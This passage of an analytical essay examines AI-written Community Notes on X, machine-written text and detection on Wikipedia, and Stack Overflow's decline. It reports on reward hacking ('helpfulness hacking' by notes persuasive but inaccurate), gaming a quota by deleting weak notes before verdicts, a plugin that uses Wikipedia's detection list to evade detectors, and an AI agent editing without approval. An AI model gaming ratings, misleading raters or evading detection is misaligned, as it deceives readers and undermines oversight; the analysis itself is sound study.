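Notes that score −0.08 or lower get "Not Helpful" status, and the rest stay at "Needs More Ratings". The 2022 algorithm then removed raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional outcome less than 66% of the time, and ran the calculation again. X has since added several variants of the algorithm, but 0.40 remains the main threshold.

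Most notes never get a verdict. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025), since updated with data up to June 2026, found that 9.4% of notes were Helpful and 87.1% were undecided. A note can't succeed unless it attracts raters from both sides, and *Two Fault Lines* points out that a small language community may not have enough of them.

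Contributors may have adapted to the new rule by writing notes to win agreement. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) applied both the old and new rules to notes from before and after the switch in February 2022. After the switch, the share of notes that received a verdict grew under the new rule but would have shown no clear trend under the old one. The program was also changing in other ways, so the growth may have other causes.

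### The proposal to train on ratings

In 2025, Li and colleagues proposed letting AI systems write notes while only people rated them. The ratings would also be used to train the AI systems, a method they called reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different types of raters would respond to a draft. The system would then calculate the note's expected i_n from those predictions and use it as the reward. An ordinary reward model, trained to predict average approval, could give a high reward to a note that only the larger side liked.

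They expected "helpfulness hacking", where notes are persuasive but inaccurate, to become a bigger risk as models improve, because a capable model can assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim. To help raters spot such notes, they suggested having one AI system attack a note while another defends it. They also suggested an extra reward for notes that try something new, to keep notes from converging on one bland style.

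They suggested giving human writers, who might lose interest, AI tools for research and drafting. To avoid overloading raters, X could reuse an approved note when the same claim appears in another post, though raters would need a way to reject a bad match.

### X's AI writer

Miller and colleagues reported in September 2026 on the Community Writer, a system that X's team built. Anyone can apply to run an AI writer through X's public interface, and the Community Writer uses the same interface and follows the same rules.

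It starts with posts that users have flagged by requesting a note or asking Grok whether the post is true. A model predicts which of these posts will get a Helpful note, and the system drops most of the rest. Two versions of Grok then research each remaining post and draft up to three notes apiece. One is the general model Grok 4.20, which gets detailed instructions. The other, CN Grok, gets much shorter instructions because X's team trained it further on Community Notes data.

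Several filters check the drafts:

- One is another customized Grok model, trained to predict whether a note will reach Helpful status.
- One compares the draft with the writer's 100 latest Helpful notes and 100 latest failures.
- One examines screenshots of the post and the cited pages, to make sure, for example, that a source really contains the photograph in question.

After submission, a further model checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that are likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

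Miller and colleagues describe CN Grok's training only briefly, as using "inputs about what people previously found helpful". They don't specify whether the reward was the predicted i_n that Li and colleagues proposed. Competitors may be unable to copy this training because X prohibits others from using its interface or content to train or fine-tune a foundation or frontier model.

### The quota

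X limits how many notes an AI writer can submit each day, based on its *hit rate*:

hit rate = (Helpful − Not Helpful) / (Helpful + Not Helpful + undecided)

If a writer has 25 helpful, 5 unhelpful and 70 undecided notes, its hit rate is (25 − 5) / 100 = 20%, which allows the maximum of 500 notes a day. With 15 helpful, 5 unhelpful and 80 undecided notes, the rate would be 10% and the limit 50. X also caps the daily limit at five times the writer's recent daily average, so a writer must average at least 100 notes a day to be allowed 500.

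The two-week version of the calculation leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that writers don't lose quota over posts that few people saw. Counted this way, human notes average 10.4% Helpful and 9.0% Not Helpful, a hit rate of 1.4%. An AI writer with that record could submit about five notes a day.

This quota should discourage spam, but it also gives writers a reason to avoid contested subjects. An accurate note that splits raters along political lines usually stays undecided, which lowers the hit rate as much as a mediocre note would. Writers can also protect their quota by deleting notes early. A deleted note still counts toward the total, but X doesn't subtract it if the writer deletes it before it gets Not Helpful status. In the first example, deleting all five unhelpful notes in time would raise the hit rate from 20% to 25%.

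### Results in June 2026

From June 2 to 29, X's team stopped updating the system so they could measure it. The Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown, though its notes received only 22% of all ratings. Among posts with a Helpful note, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human ones. In September 2026, people and AI writers together produced 86% more Helpful notes per day than people alone had just before the first AI writer joined a year earlier.

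The people who published these results run both the program and the writer, so they have an interest in the writer's success. They have released its code, and X publishes the notes and ratings, so outsiders can check many of the figures.

The results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the training contributed. Filtering out weak drafts and submitting notes early also help. X's team let the system submit a Grok 4.20 note alongside the one from CN Grok on a random 10% of posts. Comparing those pairs would be a first step toward measuring the training's effect, though the two models also had different instructions.

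Outsiders took a while to learn who ran the leading AI accounts. Indicator reported that eight of these accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, and described their operators as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. In October, DiResta (2026) wrote in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the program. Volunteers still decide which notes appear, but X now writes many of the notes they choose from.

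### How AI notes compare with human notes

Three other studies compare AI and human notes. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer and compared its notes with human notes on the same posts. They aren't fully independent of X, because they co-wrote the 2025 proposal with its staff. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes government regulation of content moderation, covered every AI writer in the program's first seven months in *AI Writers on Community Notes*. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) mainly covers notes that Grok drafts and volunteers help revise, but also gives figures for the other kinds of notes.

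| Study | Period | AI notes rated Helpful | Human notes rated Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Li and Bakker | November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| De and colleagues | February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |

Li and Bakker's result looks like an outlier, partly because they compared notes on the same posts. Across the whole program, people also write notes on obscure posts that few raters see, which lowers the human average. Some human notes argue that a post needs no correction, a kind of note AI writers can't submit. These notes made up 17.6% of human notes in the R Street data, but leaving them out would raise the human rate to 10.8% at most, so they explain only a little of the gap.

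Timing also put Li and Bakker's AI writer at a disadvantage. It could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, and by then people had usually written notes already. Its notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes, and the penalty on i_n holds down the scores of notes with few ratings. To correct for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference.

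The AI notes' advantage also varied with raters' politics. On a scale from 0 to 1, centrist and left-leaning raters scored them about 0.10 higher than human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Li and Bakker used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini without training it on any ratings, so a model doesn't need such training to write notes that people like.

The R Street study also calculates a success rate of 88.8% for AI notes and 68.5% for human ones, counting only notes that reached a verdict. It treats this rate as a measure of quality, but a writer can raise it without writing better notes by deleting weak ones before the verdict. Miller and colleagues report that deletion lowers their own writer's share of Not Helpful notes.

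In all these comparisons, raters complained that AI notes were unnecessary. In Li and Bakker's data, 36.6% of unfavorable ratings for AI notes included this complaint, compared with 25.7% for human notes. Some of the AI notes corrected jokes or personal opinions.

Volunteers' suggestions improved the notes that Grok drafts and people revise, but only 1.8% of these notes reached Helpful status. The main problem was a lack of raters, though counting each revision as a new note may also lower that figure. The median note had five raters, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human ones. Only 41% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second. The notes did reach neglected posts, since 76.5% of the posts had no other proposed note.

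### Whether AI notes add to human work or displace it

Human participation was falling well before AI writers arrived. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that 46% of people who wrote their first note in the first half of 2023 were still active a year later, compared with 40% of those who started in the second half. Both measurements predate March 2025, when people began tagging Grok in posts to ask whether a claim was true. Indicator reported that the share of notes reaching Helpful status also dropped, from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025.

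It isn't clear why people left. In an early version of the analysis, writers whose first note was published were 5% more likely to write another. The updated version compares people whose first notes scored just above and just below 0.40. It estimates an increase of 9.6 percentage points, but the range is −3.3 to 23.5, so there may be no effect. When a fault in May 2025 briefly hid every note on X, the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level, which suggests that many people keep contributing even when nobody outside the program sees their work.

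The R Street study argues that AI notes are "genuine additive note-writing capacity". Human output stayed between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month while AI output grew from 93 in September 2025 to 8,109 in February 2026. This is good evidence that AI writers didn't drive people away in those months. But AI writers produced only 12.7% of all notes in the study's last month, and they became far more prominent soon after. Indicator reported that their share of Helpful notes was 11% in December, and its tracker, *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, showed 53.6% by mid-May. The tracker's figure includes notes that people help revise.

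Miller and colleagues also call AI writing additive because 42% of posts had only AI notes. They infer that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. But the same pattern would appear if AI notes were displacing human ones. The Community Writer was first on 60% of the posts where it and someone else both proposed a note, so some people who would have written a note probably found one already there.

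Their figures allow a rough estimate. For every 100 Helpful notes before the AI writers joined, there were 186 a year later. If the Community Writer still produced 52% of them, as in June, it wrote about 97, leaving 89 for people and all other AI writers. People therefore wrote at least 11% fewer Helpful notes than before. The AI notes far outnumber the lost human ones, so most of them added to the total. The estimate can't show whether AI writers caused the human decline, which may have continued from earlier years.

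Volunteers matter even more as raters, because AI systems can't rate notes. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues count about 605,000 people who rate at least one note a month, compared with roughly 40,000 who write one. The R Street study found that AI writers' notes took 304 ratings for each one that became Helpful, compared with 908 for people's notes, so AI notes make better use of raters' time. But AI and human notes still compete for ratings, and in June, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than the ten that Helpful status effectively requires. If AI notes take ratings that human notes would have received, fewer human notes will appear. X could test whether AI notes lead people to write fewer notes or take ratings from the notes people do write. It would delay its own notes on a random set of posts, then count the notes people write there and the ratings those notes get.

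### Whether Helpful status selects accurate notes or agreeable ones

The best evidence that notes are accurate is the outside study that judged 97% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. It came out in 2024, before AI writers joined, so people wrote those notes and nobody had trained a model to win their raters' approval. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) also cites research showing that notes agree with professional fact-checkers much more often than they disagree.

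Wojcik and colleagues tested notes on representative samples of Twitter users. People who saw a note chosen by the algorithm were 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw the post alone. In an earlier round, notes chosen by the new algorithm reduced agreement by 41%, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. A persuasive false note could also change minds, so measuring agreement would be a poor test for helpfulness hacking.

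Volunteer raters saw little difference in accuracy between AI and human notes. In Li and Bakker's study, 24.0% of unfavorable ratings for AI notes included the label "incorrect", compared with 22.6% for human notes, a difference that could easily be chance. But raters found AI notes better sourced and less argumentative, so the AI notes' advantage seems to come from sources and tone, at least as far as raters could tell.

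The evidence that accurate notes fail to get Helpful status is much stronger. *Community Notes* (2025) cites a report that 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation never got enough agreement to appear. In the simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), the algorithm missed 1.3% of helpful notes when every user rated every note, but over 40% under more realistic conditions.

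*The Laziness of the Crowd* (Wack, Warren and Alam, 2026) found that notes on vaccine claims were less likely to reach Helpful status when the claims were harder to check. The study covered notes on about 2,250 posts, and 382 people judged how hard each claim would be to check. The researchers think raters avoid the effort, which would leave the most plausible falsehoods uncorrected.

An AI writer optimized for Helpful status has an incentive to avoid such claims too, and X's filter discards some posts that deserve a note. The largest feed of flagged posts included 73.4% of the posts on which people wrote a Helpful note. After the filter removed posts it classified as unpromising, the feed included only 55.8% of them, a drop of about a quarter. Human writers can still cover the discarded posts if enough of those writers keep contributing.

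Inaccurate notes could be harder to catch. X's team trained three models on the same community's judgments: CN Grok, which writes notes, a filter that predicts Helpful status, and a model that deletes weak notes. A false claim that appeals to raters on both sides could therefore get past all three. The screenshot filter is partly independent, but it mainly checks whether the sources match the pictures or video in a post. None of these studies had experts check the trained model's notes. Experts could compare CN Grok's notes with human notes that have similar scores, without knowing who wrote each one. If CN Grok's contained more errors, that would be direct evidence of helpfulness hacking.

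## Machine-written text on Wikipedia and the editors' rules

Unlike Community Notes, which X shows to everyone only after volunteers have approved them, most Wikipedia edits go live at once, and other editors check them later if they have time. Editors have long decided which newcomers to trust partly by how well they write. According to Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), the nonprofit's chief technology officer, Sage Ross, said at a panel in September 2026 that coherent writing that showed familiarity with a subject used to be a good sign, but a chatbot can now produce it about anything. Wiki Education brings students and academics to Wikipedia, and it has checked the results more closely than almost anyone.

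### Text that resembles an article

Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires a claim to have a source, and a reader who opens the source should find the claim in it. A model pretrained on Wikipedia learns to predict the words of articles and their footnotes, so it learns what a citation looks like and where one usually goes. It can learn this without connecting a claim to the passage that supports it, so pretraining doesn't teach it to meet the policy.

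Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing, a guide that editors wrote to help each other find machine-written text, describes how models tend to replace specific facts with statements that would suit many subjects. For example, "inventor of the first train-coupling device" might become "a revolutionary titan of industry". Models also seem to have picked up Wikipedia's internal rules. When asked for an article, they often mention the subject's "independent coverage", a phrase from the guideline on which subjects deserve an article. A human editor would use that phrase when defending the article, not in the article itself.

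Early chatbots often invented their sources. Newer ones can search the web and usually cite real sources, but they may get the contents wrong. The Taiwanese news report *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) describes an article about the beetle *Estola albosignata* in which a machine-written passage cited German and French sources. Both existed but were off topic, and the French one was about a different species.

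Training on FActScore wouldn't necessarily fix this, because FActScore doesn't check the sources a model cites. A sentence that Wikipedia supports would get a full score even if its footnote were irrelevant.

### Estimating the amount

In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) made an early estimate of how many new Wikipedia articles contain machine-written text. They ran two detectors on 2,909 English articles created in August 2024 and on 2,965 articles from before March 2022, when hardly anyone was writing with language models. They set each detector to flag about 1% of the older articles. GPTZero, a commercial detector, then flagged 156 of the new ones, or 5.4%. Subtracting the 1% leaves about 4.4%, which they treat as a lower bound because detectors also miss some machine-written text.

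A standard formula shows how much the misses matter. If p is the true share of machine-written articles, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of human articles that it flags by mistake, then

share flagged = p · s + (1 − p) · f, so p = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

If the detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written articles and catches every machine-written one, then 4.4% of the articles are machine-written. If it catches only 60% of the machine-written ones, the share is 7.4%. Brooks and colleagues didn't estimate how many the detector catches, because they had no set of articles they knew to be machine-written.

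A flag from one detector is weak evidence that a particular article is machine-written. If GPTZero wrongly flags 1% of human articles, people wrote about 28 of the 156 articles it flagged, or more than one in six. Agreement between detectors is much stronger evidence. The second detector, Binoculars, flagged 96 new articles, 45 of which GPTZero also flagged. Among the older articles, the two tools flagged 39 and 31, slightly more than the intended 1%, with no article flagged by both.

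The researchers then read the 45 articles and looked up who had created them. Eight advertised something, such as a winery or a restaurant. One described an estate in the United Kingdom whose former residents were supposedly notable. The moderator who deleted the article noticed that one reference was labeled "fictional" and that the house was for sale. Another eight pushed a point of view, including five on Albanian history by one user, whom Wikipedia later banned for running several accounts. But some of the 45 were translations, and others were well organized, had good citations, and came from people who seemed to know their subject.

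Ellia Lebleu gave more recent figures in an October 2026 interview with IEEE Spectrum, *How Wikipedia's Editors Keep the Online Encyclopedia Human-Written*. Lebleu is a doctoral student in AI who co-founded WikiProject AI Cleanup, the volunteer group behind the guide. According to Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026), a machine-written French summary, Lebleu worked with the company Pangram, whose detector had flagged nothing written before ChatGPT. The detector flagged about 20% of new articles and drafts in late 2025 and 15% to 16% in early 2026.

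Wiki Education also used Pangram, on articles by people in its own programs. The estimates compare as follows:

| Source | Text tested | Detector | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks and colleagues | New English articles, August 2024 | GPTZero | 5.4% |
| Wiki Education | New articles from its programs, 2022 to mid-2025 | Pangram | 5.8% |
| Lebleu | New articles and drafts, late 2025 | Pangram | about 20% |
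| Lebleu | New articles and drafts, early 2026 | Pangram | 15% to 16% |

These figures don't form a single trend, because Lebleu's include drafts, many of which never become articles, and Wiki Education's average includes months before ChatGPT existed. Lebleu doesn't know whether the drop in early 2026 happened because stricter rules reduced the amount of machine-written text or because newer models wrote text that Pangram couldn't yet detect.

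All four figures describe new text, so the share across the whole encyclopedia must be far lower. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of all crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The estimate corrects for the detector's false positives and false negatives, and allows both error rates to vary with language, length and type of site. The share was 11.6% on the few hundred most widely linked domains, which include Wikimedia's.

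### What checking the citations found

Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that in 2025 the organization ran all 3,078 new articles its programs had produced since 2022 through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which flagged 178. None of the 178 dated from before ChatGPT, and the share of articles flagged rose from term to term. About half the staff then spent a month reading the flagged articles to check what they contained.

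The staff had expected invented sources, but found them in only 7% of the articles, or about 12. More than two-thirds of the articles had a less obvious problem, in which plausible sentences cited real, relevant sources that didn't include the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem. The staff couldn't tell from the source whether such a sentence was true, so somebody would have had to research it from scratch.

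Wiki Education reports no similar check of unflagged articles, so the review can't show how much worse the machine-written ones were. People cite sources carelessly too, though it would be surprising if human editors got nearly every citation wrong. The flagged articles came mostly from beginners, and Ross and his colleagues think experienced editors are much less likely to paste in text without checking it.

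The organization then began scanning participants' edits almost as they made them, using a free service from Pangram, and emailing anyone whose text the detector flagged. Of the 6,357 new editors it supported in fall 2025, 5% added flagged text to live articles, compared with the roughly 25% it had expected from the earlier trend. There was no comparison group without the emails and new training, so the difference depends on that projection being right. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), published six months later, reports that the flagged share of student work had fallen every term since the emails began, to just over 10%. That figure includes exercises and drafts as well as live articles.

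### When a detector or an editor gets it wrong

A detector that works well on finished articles can do badly on other kinds of text. Pangram wrongly flagged some students' bibliographies and outlines, which contain few full sentences, and Wiki Education had to stop sending alerts for those exercises. In other cases the flag was right but the student wasn't to blame, having copied a machine-written section from an existing article to improve it.

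Most tests of detectors use whole articles that a model wrote from a simple request. For *TSM-Bench*, Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026) instead had models do tasks that editors often give them, such as continuing a paragraph, summarizing an article or making a biased sentence neutral. They tested 12 detectors in three languages, and accuracy was 10% to 40% lower than in earlier tests, because a model working from existing material writes more like the people who wrote it. Pangram wasn't among the 12, and none of the models that wrote the text was newer than early 2025. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports a similar result. In every setting it covered, a few measures of style, mainly of how varied and predictable the wording is, separated machine-written text from human text, but text that a model had only edited showed no consistent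 pattern.

Detection errors may also affect some groups of people more than others. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) cites a test of seven older detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. Of these essays, 89 were flagged as machine-written by at least one detector, and 18 by all seven. Newer detectors may be much better, but the risk matters for Wikipedia because many of its editors write in a second language.

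People's judgment isn't a reliable way to identify machine-written text. Wikipedia's guide cites a 2025 study in which people did no better than chance at telling it from human writing. In another study, experts recognized 90% of machine-written texts and mistook 3.3% of human-written texts for machine-written ones, while people who rarely used chatbots did little better than chance. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) catalogs the reasons people give for suspecting AI. Many are specific, and some are shortcuts to sections of Wikipedia's guide. Others are circular, such as "LLM-like language".

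A mistaken accusation of using AI can harm a volunteer editor. In the discussion *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a Wikipedia editor of 16 years describes being wrongly accused over an article that was mostly the editor's own work. The editor says formal complaints to Wikipedia's arbitration committee and to the Wikimedia Foundation had not resolved the matter. This is one side of a dispute that was still going on.

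### From cleanup to prohibition

WikiProject AI Cleanup began in December 2023, when several editors noticed that odd new articles kept using phrases such as "rich cultural heritage" and that some ended with a section on why the subject mattered. Lebleu told 404 Media for *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* that the editors then reproduced the style with ChatGPT, which gave them phrases to search for.

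Deleting a Wikipedia article normally requires a waiting period or a discussion, often lasting a week. In August 2025, editors agreed that an administrator could immediately delete the clearest cases of unreviewed machine-written articles. One supporter, quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*, argued that quickly generated bogus content is a problem unless it can be deleted just as quickly. The rule, known as G15, applies when an article contains unmistakable signs that nobody reviewed the text, such as a chatbot's reply to its user or references that don't exist. Administrators must first rule out innocent explanations like a typing error or a dead link. A high score from an AI detector doesn't count as such a sign. The article's creator can contest the deletion.

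An early guideline prohibited only new articles that a model had written from scratch. On March 20, 2026, editors voted 44 to 2 for a broader one. (Early reports, including Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI generated articles*, gave the count as 40 to 2.) The guideline prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content, because such text often violates Wikipedia's core policies. It has two exceptions:

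- Editors may ask a model for small improvements to their own writing, and use them after checking that the model hasn't added anything. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, notes that the earlier guideline was less clear about this.
- Editors may use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, subject to separate rules.

The second exception is probably harder to police, because an editor who can't read the original language has no easy way to notice an invented sentence. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes an organization called OKA whose paid translators pasted articles into chatbots. The translators had instructions to check the results, but editors still found errors in the translations.

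The guideline also gives editors some protection, since a suspicious style isn't enough to justify sanctions. It applies only to the English edition, and editions in other languages set their own rules.

Older rules already covered software that edits by itself. Wikipedia has allowed bots since 2002, but a bot needs approval and a human supervisor. Editors blocked an AI agent for editing without approval, so they didn't have to check its edits one by one to prove they were bad.

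It is too early to tell how well the March guideline works. Lebleu told IEEE Spectrum that Claude sometimes refuses to write a Wikipedia article and mentions the encyclopedia's rules. If every large provider's models did the same, it would stop some people who don't know about the guideline, but not people who use open-weight models, which anyone can modify.

### The work of checking

*When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026), a study of Korean Wikipedia, cites a finding by Zhou and colleagues that language models make difficult editing tasks easier to attempt but leave other editors to evaluate, verify and adapt the results. Lebleu mentions accounts that produced five articles of several thousand words each within five minutes. Checking even one of these articles means opening every source, some of which may be behind a paywall or in another language.

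Wiki Education's staff put far more time into cleaning up the 178 articles than the contributors had probably spent creating them, and concluded that it would have been quicker to research and write such articles themselves than to verify them. They moved recent articles back to draft pages, cut others down to a few verifiable sentences and proposed the worst for deletion. Other editors blocked some of those deletions, which created more work.

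Wiki Education has paid staff, but volunteers do most of this work. The cleanup group asks them to check a suspect article's first version and its author's other recent edits, talk to the author before assuming bad faith, and take unresolved cases to a public noticeboard. By early 2026, a growing share of reports to administrators were about language models, and editors "were being overwhelmed", according to a statement in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*.

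These problems come from people using chatbots to write, and would exist even if no developer had used Wikipedia as a reward in training. But they take time from the same editors who remove vandalism and hidden advertising, including edits meant to influence models. Ross pointed out that promoting a company in a neutral, encyclopedic tone once took some skill. Chatbots now provide that tone for free.

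One remedy is to have the person who added suspect text check it. When the detector Pangram flags a participant's text in a live article, Wiki Education removes the text and asks the participant to quote the source passage that supports each claim. If the participant can do so, the text may go back. This is fair even when Pangram is wrong, since a person who wrote the text from sources can usually find the passages again.

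### A list of signs becomes a list of instructions

The guide collects habits of wording and formatting from real articles, drafts and comments, with dated examples, so that editors know which text to check more closely. According to its introduction, the list is descriptive and doesn't set rules for how to write.

In January 2026 a plugin called Humanizer began using the list to tell a language model which habits to avoid. This isn't training, because the plugin changes the model's instructions and not its weights, but it still makes the list a target for the model's output.

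Manheim and Garrabrant would call this causal Goodhart. The signs and the unsupported claims occur together because both come from a model writing without close attention to its sources. Rewording the text removes the signs but doesn't fix the sourcing. In one of the guide's examples, from August 2025, somebody added a sentence to the article on an Australian pancake restaurant about its appearance in ABC News coverage, "underscoring its role as a well-known late-night venue". The news story cited for the sentence does not exist, so an editor who deleted the inflated ending would make the sentence read well but leave it unsupported.

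Suppose that, in a hypothetical set of 100 machine-written articles, 70 contain unsupported claims and 80 show obvious signs of machine writing, with the signs equally common in articles with and without unsupported claims. Editors who check only the articles with signs will find about 56 of the 70 bad ones. If only 20 articles showed signs, they would find about 14. The encyclopedia would contain as many unsupported claims as before, but counting suspicious articles would make the problem appear to have shrunk by three-quarters.

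Nobody knows how much Humanizer has affected Wikipedia. It appeared between Lebleu's two estimates, so it could have contributed to the drop, but so could the rules and newer models. Many people presumably use Humanizer for emails and other text unrelated to encyclopedias.

Well-meaning editors can cause the same problem by tidying up. The guide now warns them not to treat the signs as the problem, because "that could just make detection harder". Stray boldface is easy to remove, but it may be the only visible hint that nobody checked the references. The guide asks editors to fix the underlying problems or flag the article for someone else.

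### From phrases to sources and behavior

The signs themselves have changed as models have. In 2023 and early 2024, editors could search for stock phrases. By 2025 they relied more on patterns in sentence structure, which prove little individually but become more convincing as they accumulate. As of October 2026, the guide lists these as the most common signs in new text, apart from the unmistakable ones:

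- Markdown, a formatting code that chatbots use and Wikipedia doesn't
- machine-written edit summaries, the short notes in which editors explain a change
- disclaimers about which sources were available and how to use them
- vague statements that one thing has a connection with another
- stock phrases about who reported something and how much press coverage it received

Two of the five are about sources, and one is about how a person edits. The guide also says that newer chatbots often attribute their own commentary to a named critic or publication, whether or not the source contains it. This is both a sign of machine writing and a policy violation, so an editor who finds it doesn't need to prove who or what wrote the sentence.

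Editors have also moved toward looking at how fast an account produces text and what else it has added. Since September 24, 2026, English Wikipedia has had a tool called Paste Check, which recognizes some text pasted directly from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot or DeepSeek. It asks the editor whether to keep the text and, if so, why. As 林 points out, Paste Check runs before publication and doesn't check whether the sources support the text, so someone still has to check them afterwards.

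A member of the cleanup project has built a tool that uses a language model to check whether an article's references support its claims. The tool makes mistakes, but Lebleu considers it useful for finding, in bulk, citations that obviously fail this check. Wiki Education is looking for a similar tool that would work across Wikipedia.

A tool like this should be harder to game than the list of signs was. Someone who wants an article to pass can try to fool the model that compares claims with sources, but it will usually be easier to cite a source that contains the claim, which is what Wikipedia wanted all along. The tool will probably help least with books and paywalled journals, which it may be unable to open. An instructor on Wiki Education's panel observed that chatbots already tend to use free web pages over such sources, so articles may come to rely on whatever is easiest for software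 to read.

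## Falling contributions, blocked crawlers and paid access

While Wikipedia's volunteers struggle to check so much new text, the programming site Stack Overflow now receives very few new questions. Its users asked 969 in September 2026, compared with 207,169 in March 2014, its busiest month, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026). A common explanation is that AI models learned from the site's old answers and then drew away the people who would have written new ones.

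The argument is that a model trained on a site answers questions people used to take there, so fewer people visit the site and fewer ask or answer anything on it. The record would then become outdated, and later models would have less new material to learn from. Something similar happened before chatbots, when Google began showing facts from Wikipedia in its own results, which saved people a visit. But a conversation with a chatbot is also private. KIberblick points out that a public thread had a date and comments, including warnings that a solution no longer worked in a newer version, and anyone with the same problem could find it two years later.

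Most of the evidence is about the middle of this loop, where people use chatbots instead of a site. Less of it covers the effect of training on the site's text or the harm to later models.

### Stack Overflow's decline before and after ChatGPT

The main rival explanation is that Stack Overflow was already dying. By the time ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, monthly questions had fallen by almost half from their 2014 peak. Many programmers blame moderators who closed questions quickly and treated beginners harshly. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which met with closure, silence or unexplained negative scores. It also gives yearly totals:

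| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |

From 2016 to 2022, the number of new questions fell by about 8% a year. At that pace, people would have asked about 1.05 million questions in 2025, roughly ten times as many as they did. Harsh moderation can explain the slow decline but can't easily explain why it sped up so much. Moderation may still have made the later fall worse, because people who disliked the site had less reason to stay once they had an alternative.

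The monthly counts are a little unreliable because they leave out deleted questions. PPC Land reported 1,442 questions for July 2026, up a third from June. In the October data that KIberblick used, July had only 1,175, well below June. Neither version changes the overall trend.

To separate ChatGPT's effect from other causes, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with four sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were programming sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users mostly lived where ChatGPT was officially unavailable. The other two were about mathematics, which the early ChatGPT was bad at. They fitted the model

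log(posts) = site effect + week effect + β · (1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release, otherwise 0)

The week effect removes the influence of anything that affected all five sites at once, such as a holiday. The estimate of β was −0.163, and e^(−0.163) is about 0.85, so Stack Overflow had on average 15% fewer posts than expected over the first six months. The gap grew as more people started using ChatGPT, and reached about 25% by the end of April 2023.

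This method works only if the sites would have followed the same trend without ChatGPT, as they had before its release. If ChatGPT also drew some people away from the comparison sites, the true effect was larger. The estimated fall for questions alone was 10%, but this estimate was less certain. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) used a different method and found a fall of roughly 20% within 15 weeks, according to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues.

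Together these studies are strong evidence that ChatGPT caused much of the early drop. Their method can't be applied to the far larger drop since then, because good models soon became available in Russia and China and learned to do mathematics, which left no unaffected sites for comparison.

Training data probably matters too. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts fell more for programming languages with more public code on GitHub, which ChatGPT had learned from (correlation −0.45). This is consistent with people leaving soonest where models had the most to learn from, but users of popular languages may also try new tools earlier.

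### Which questions and which people went first

Simple questions on well-covered topics have become much rarer. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used a model to sort 54,600 questions about Python by difficulty. Before ChatGPT, about a third were basic. Three years later only 6.7% were, and the share of advanced questions had risen from 15% to 53.8%. Knowledge at Wharton describes a study that found a similar shift by late 2023, with questions on existing topics falling by 13.4% and those combining topics in new ways rising by 3.9%.

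If the shares that Han and colleagues measured apply to the whole site, the number of advanced questions fell by 86%, from about 16,400 in November 2022 to about 2,200 in December 2025, and basic questions fell even more. These figures don't support their conclusion that complex knowledge "persists", which rests on shares of a collapsing total.

It is less clear whether experts left first. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports that a University of Auckland study followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated that, in the first six months after ChatGPT's release, posts fell by 15% among people with over 100 earlier posts, about 22% among people with 1 to 100, and only 8% among complete newcomers.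 Burtch and colleagues, however, found a sharp fall among newcomers.

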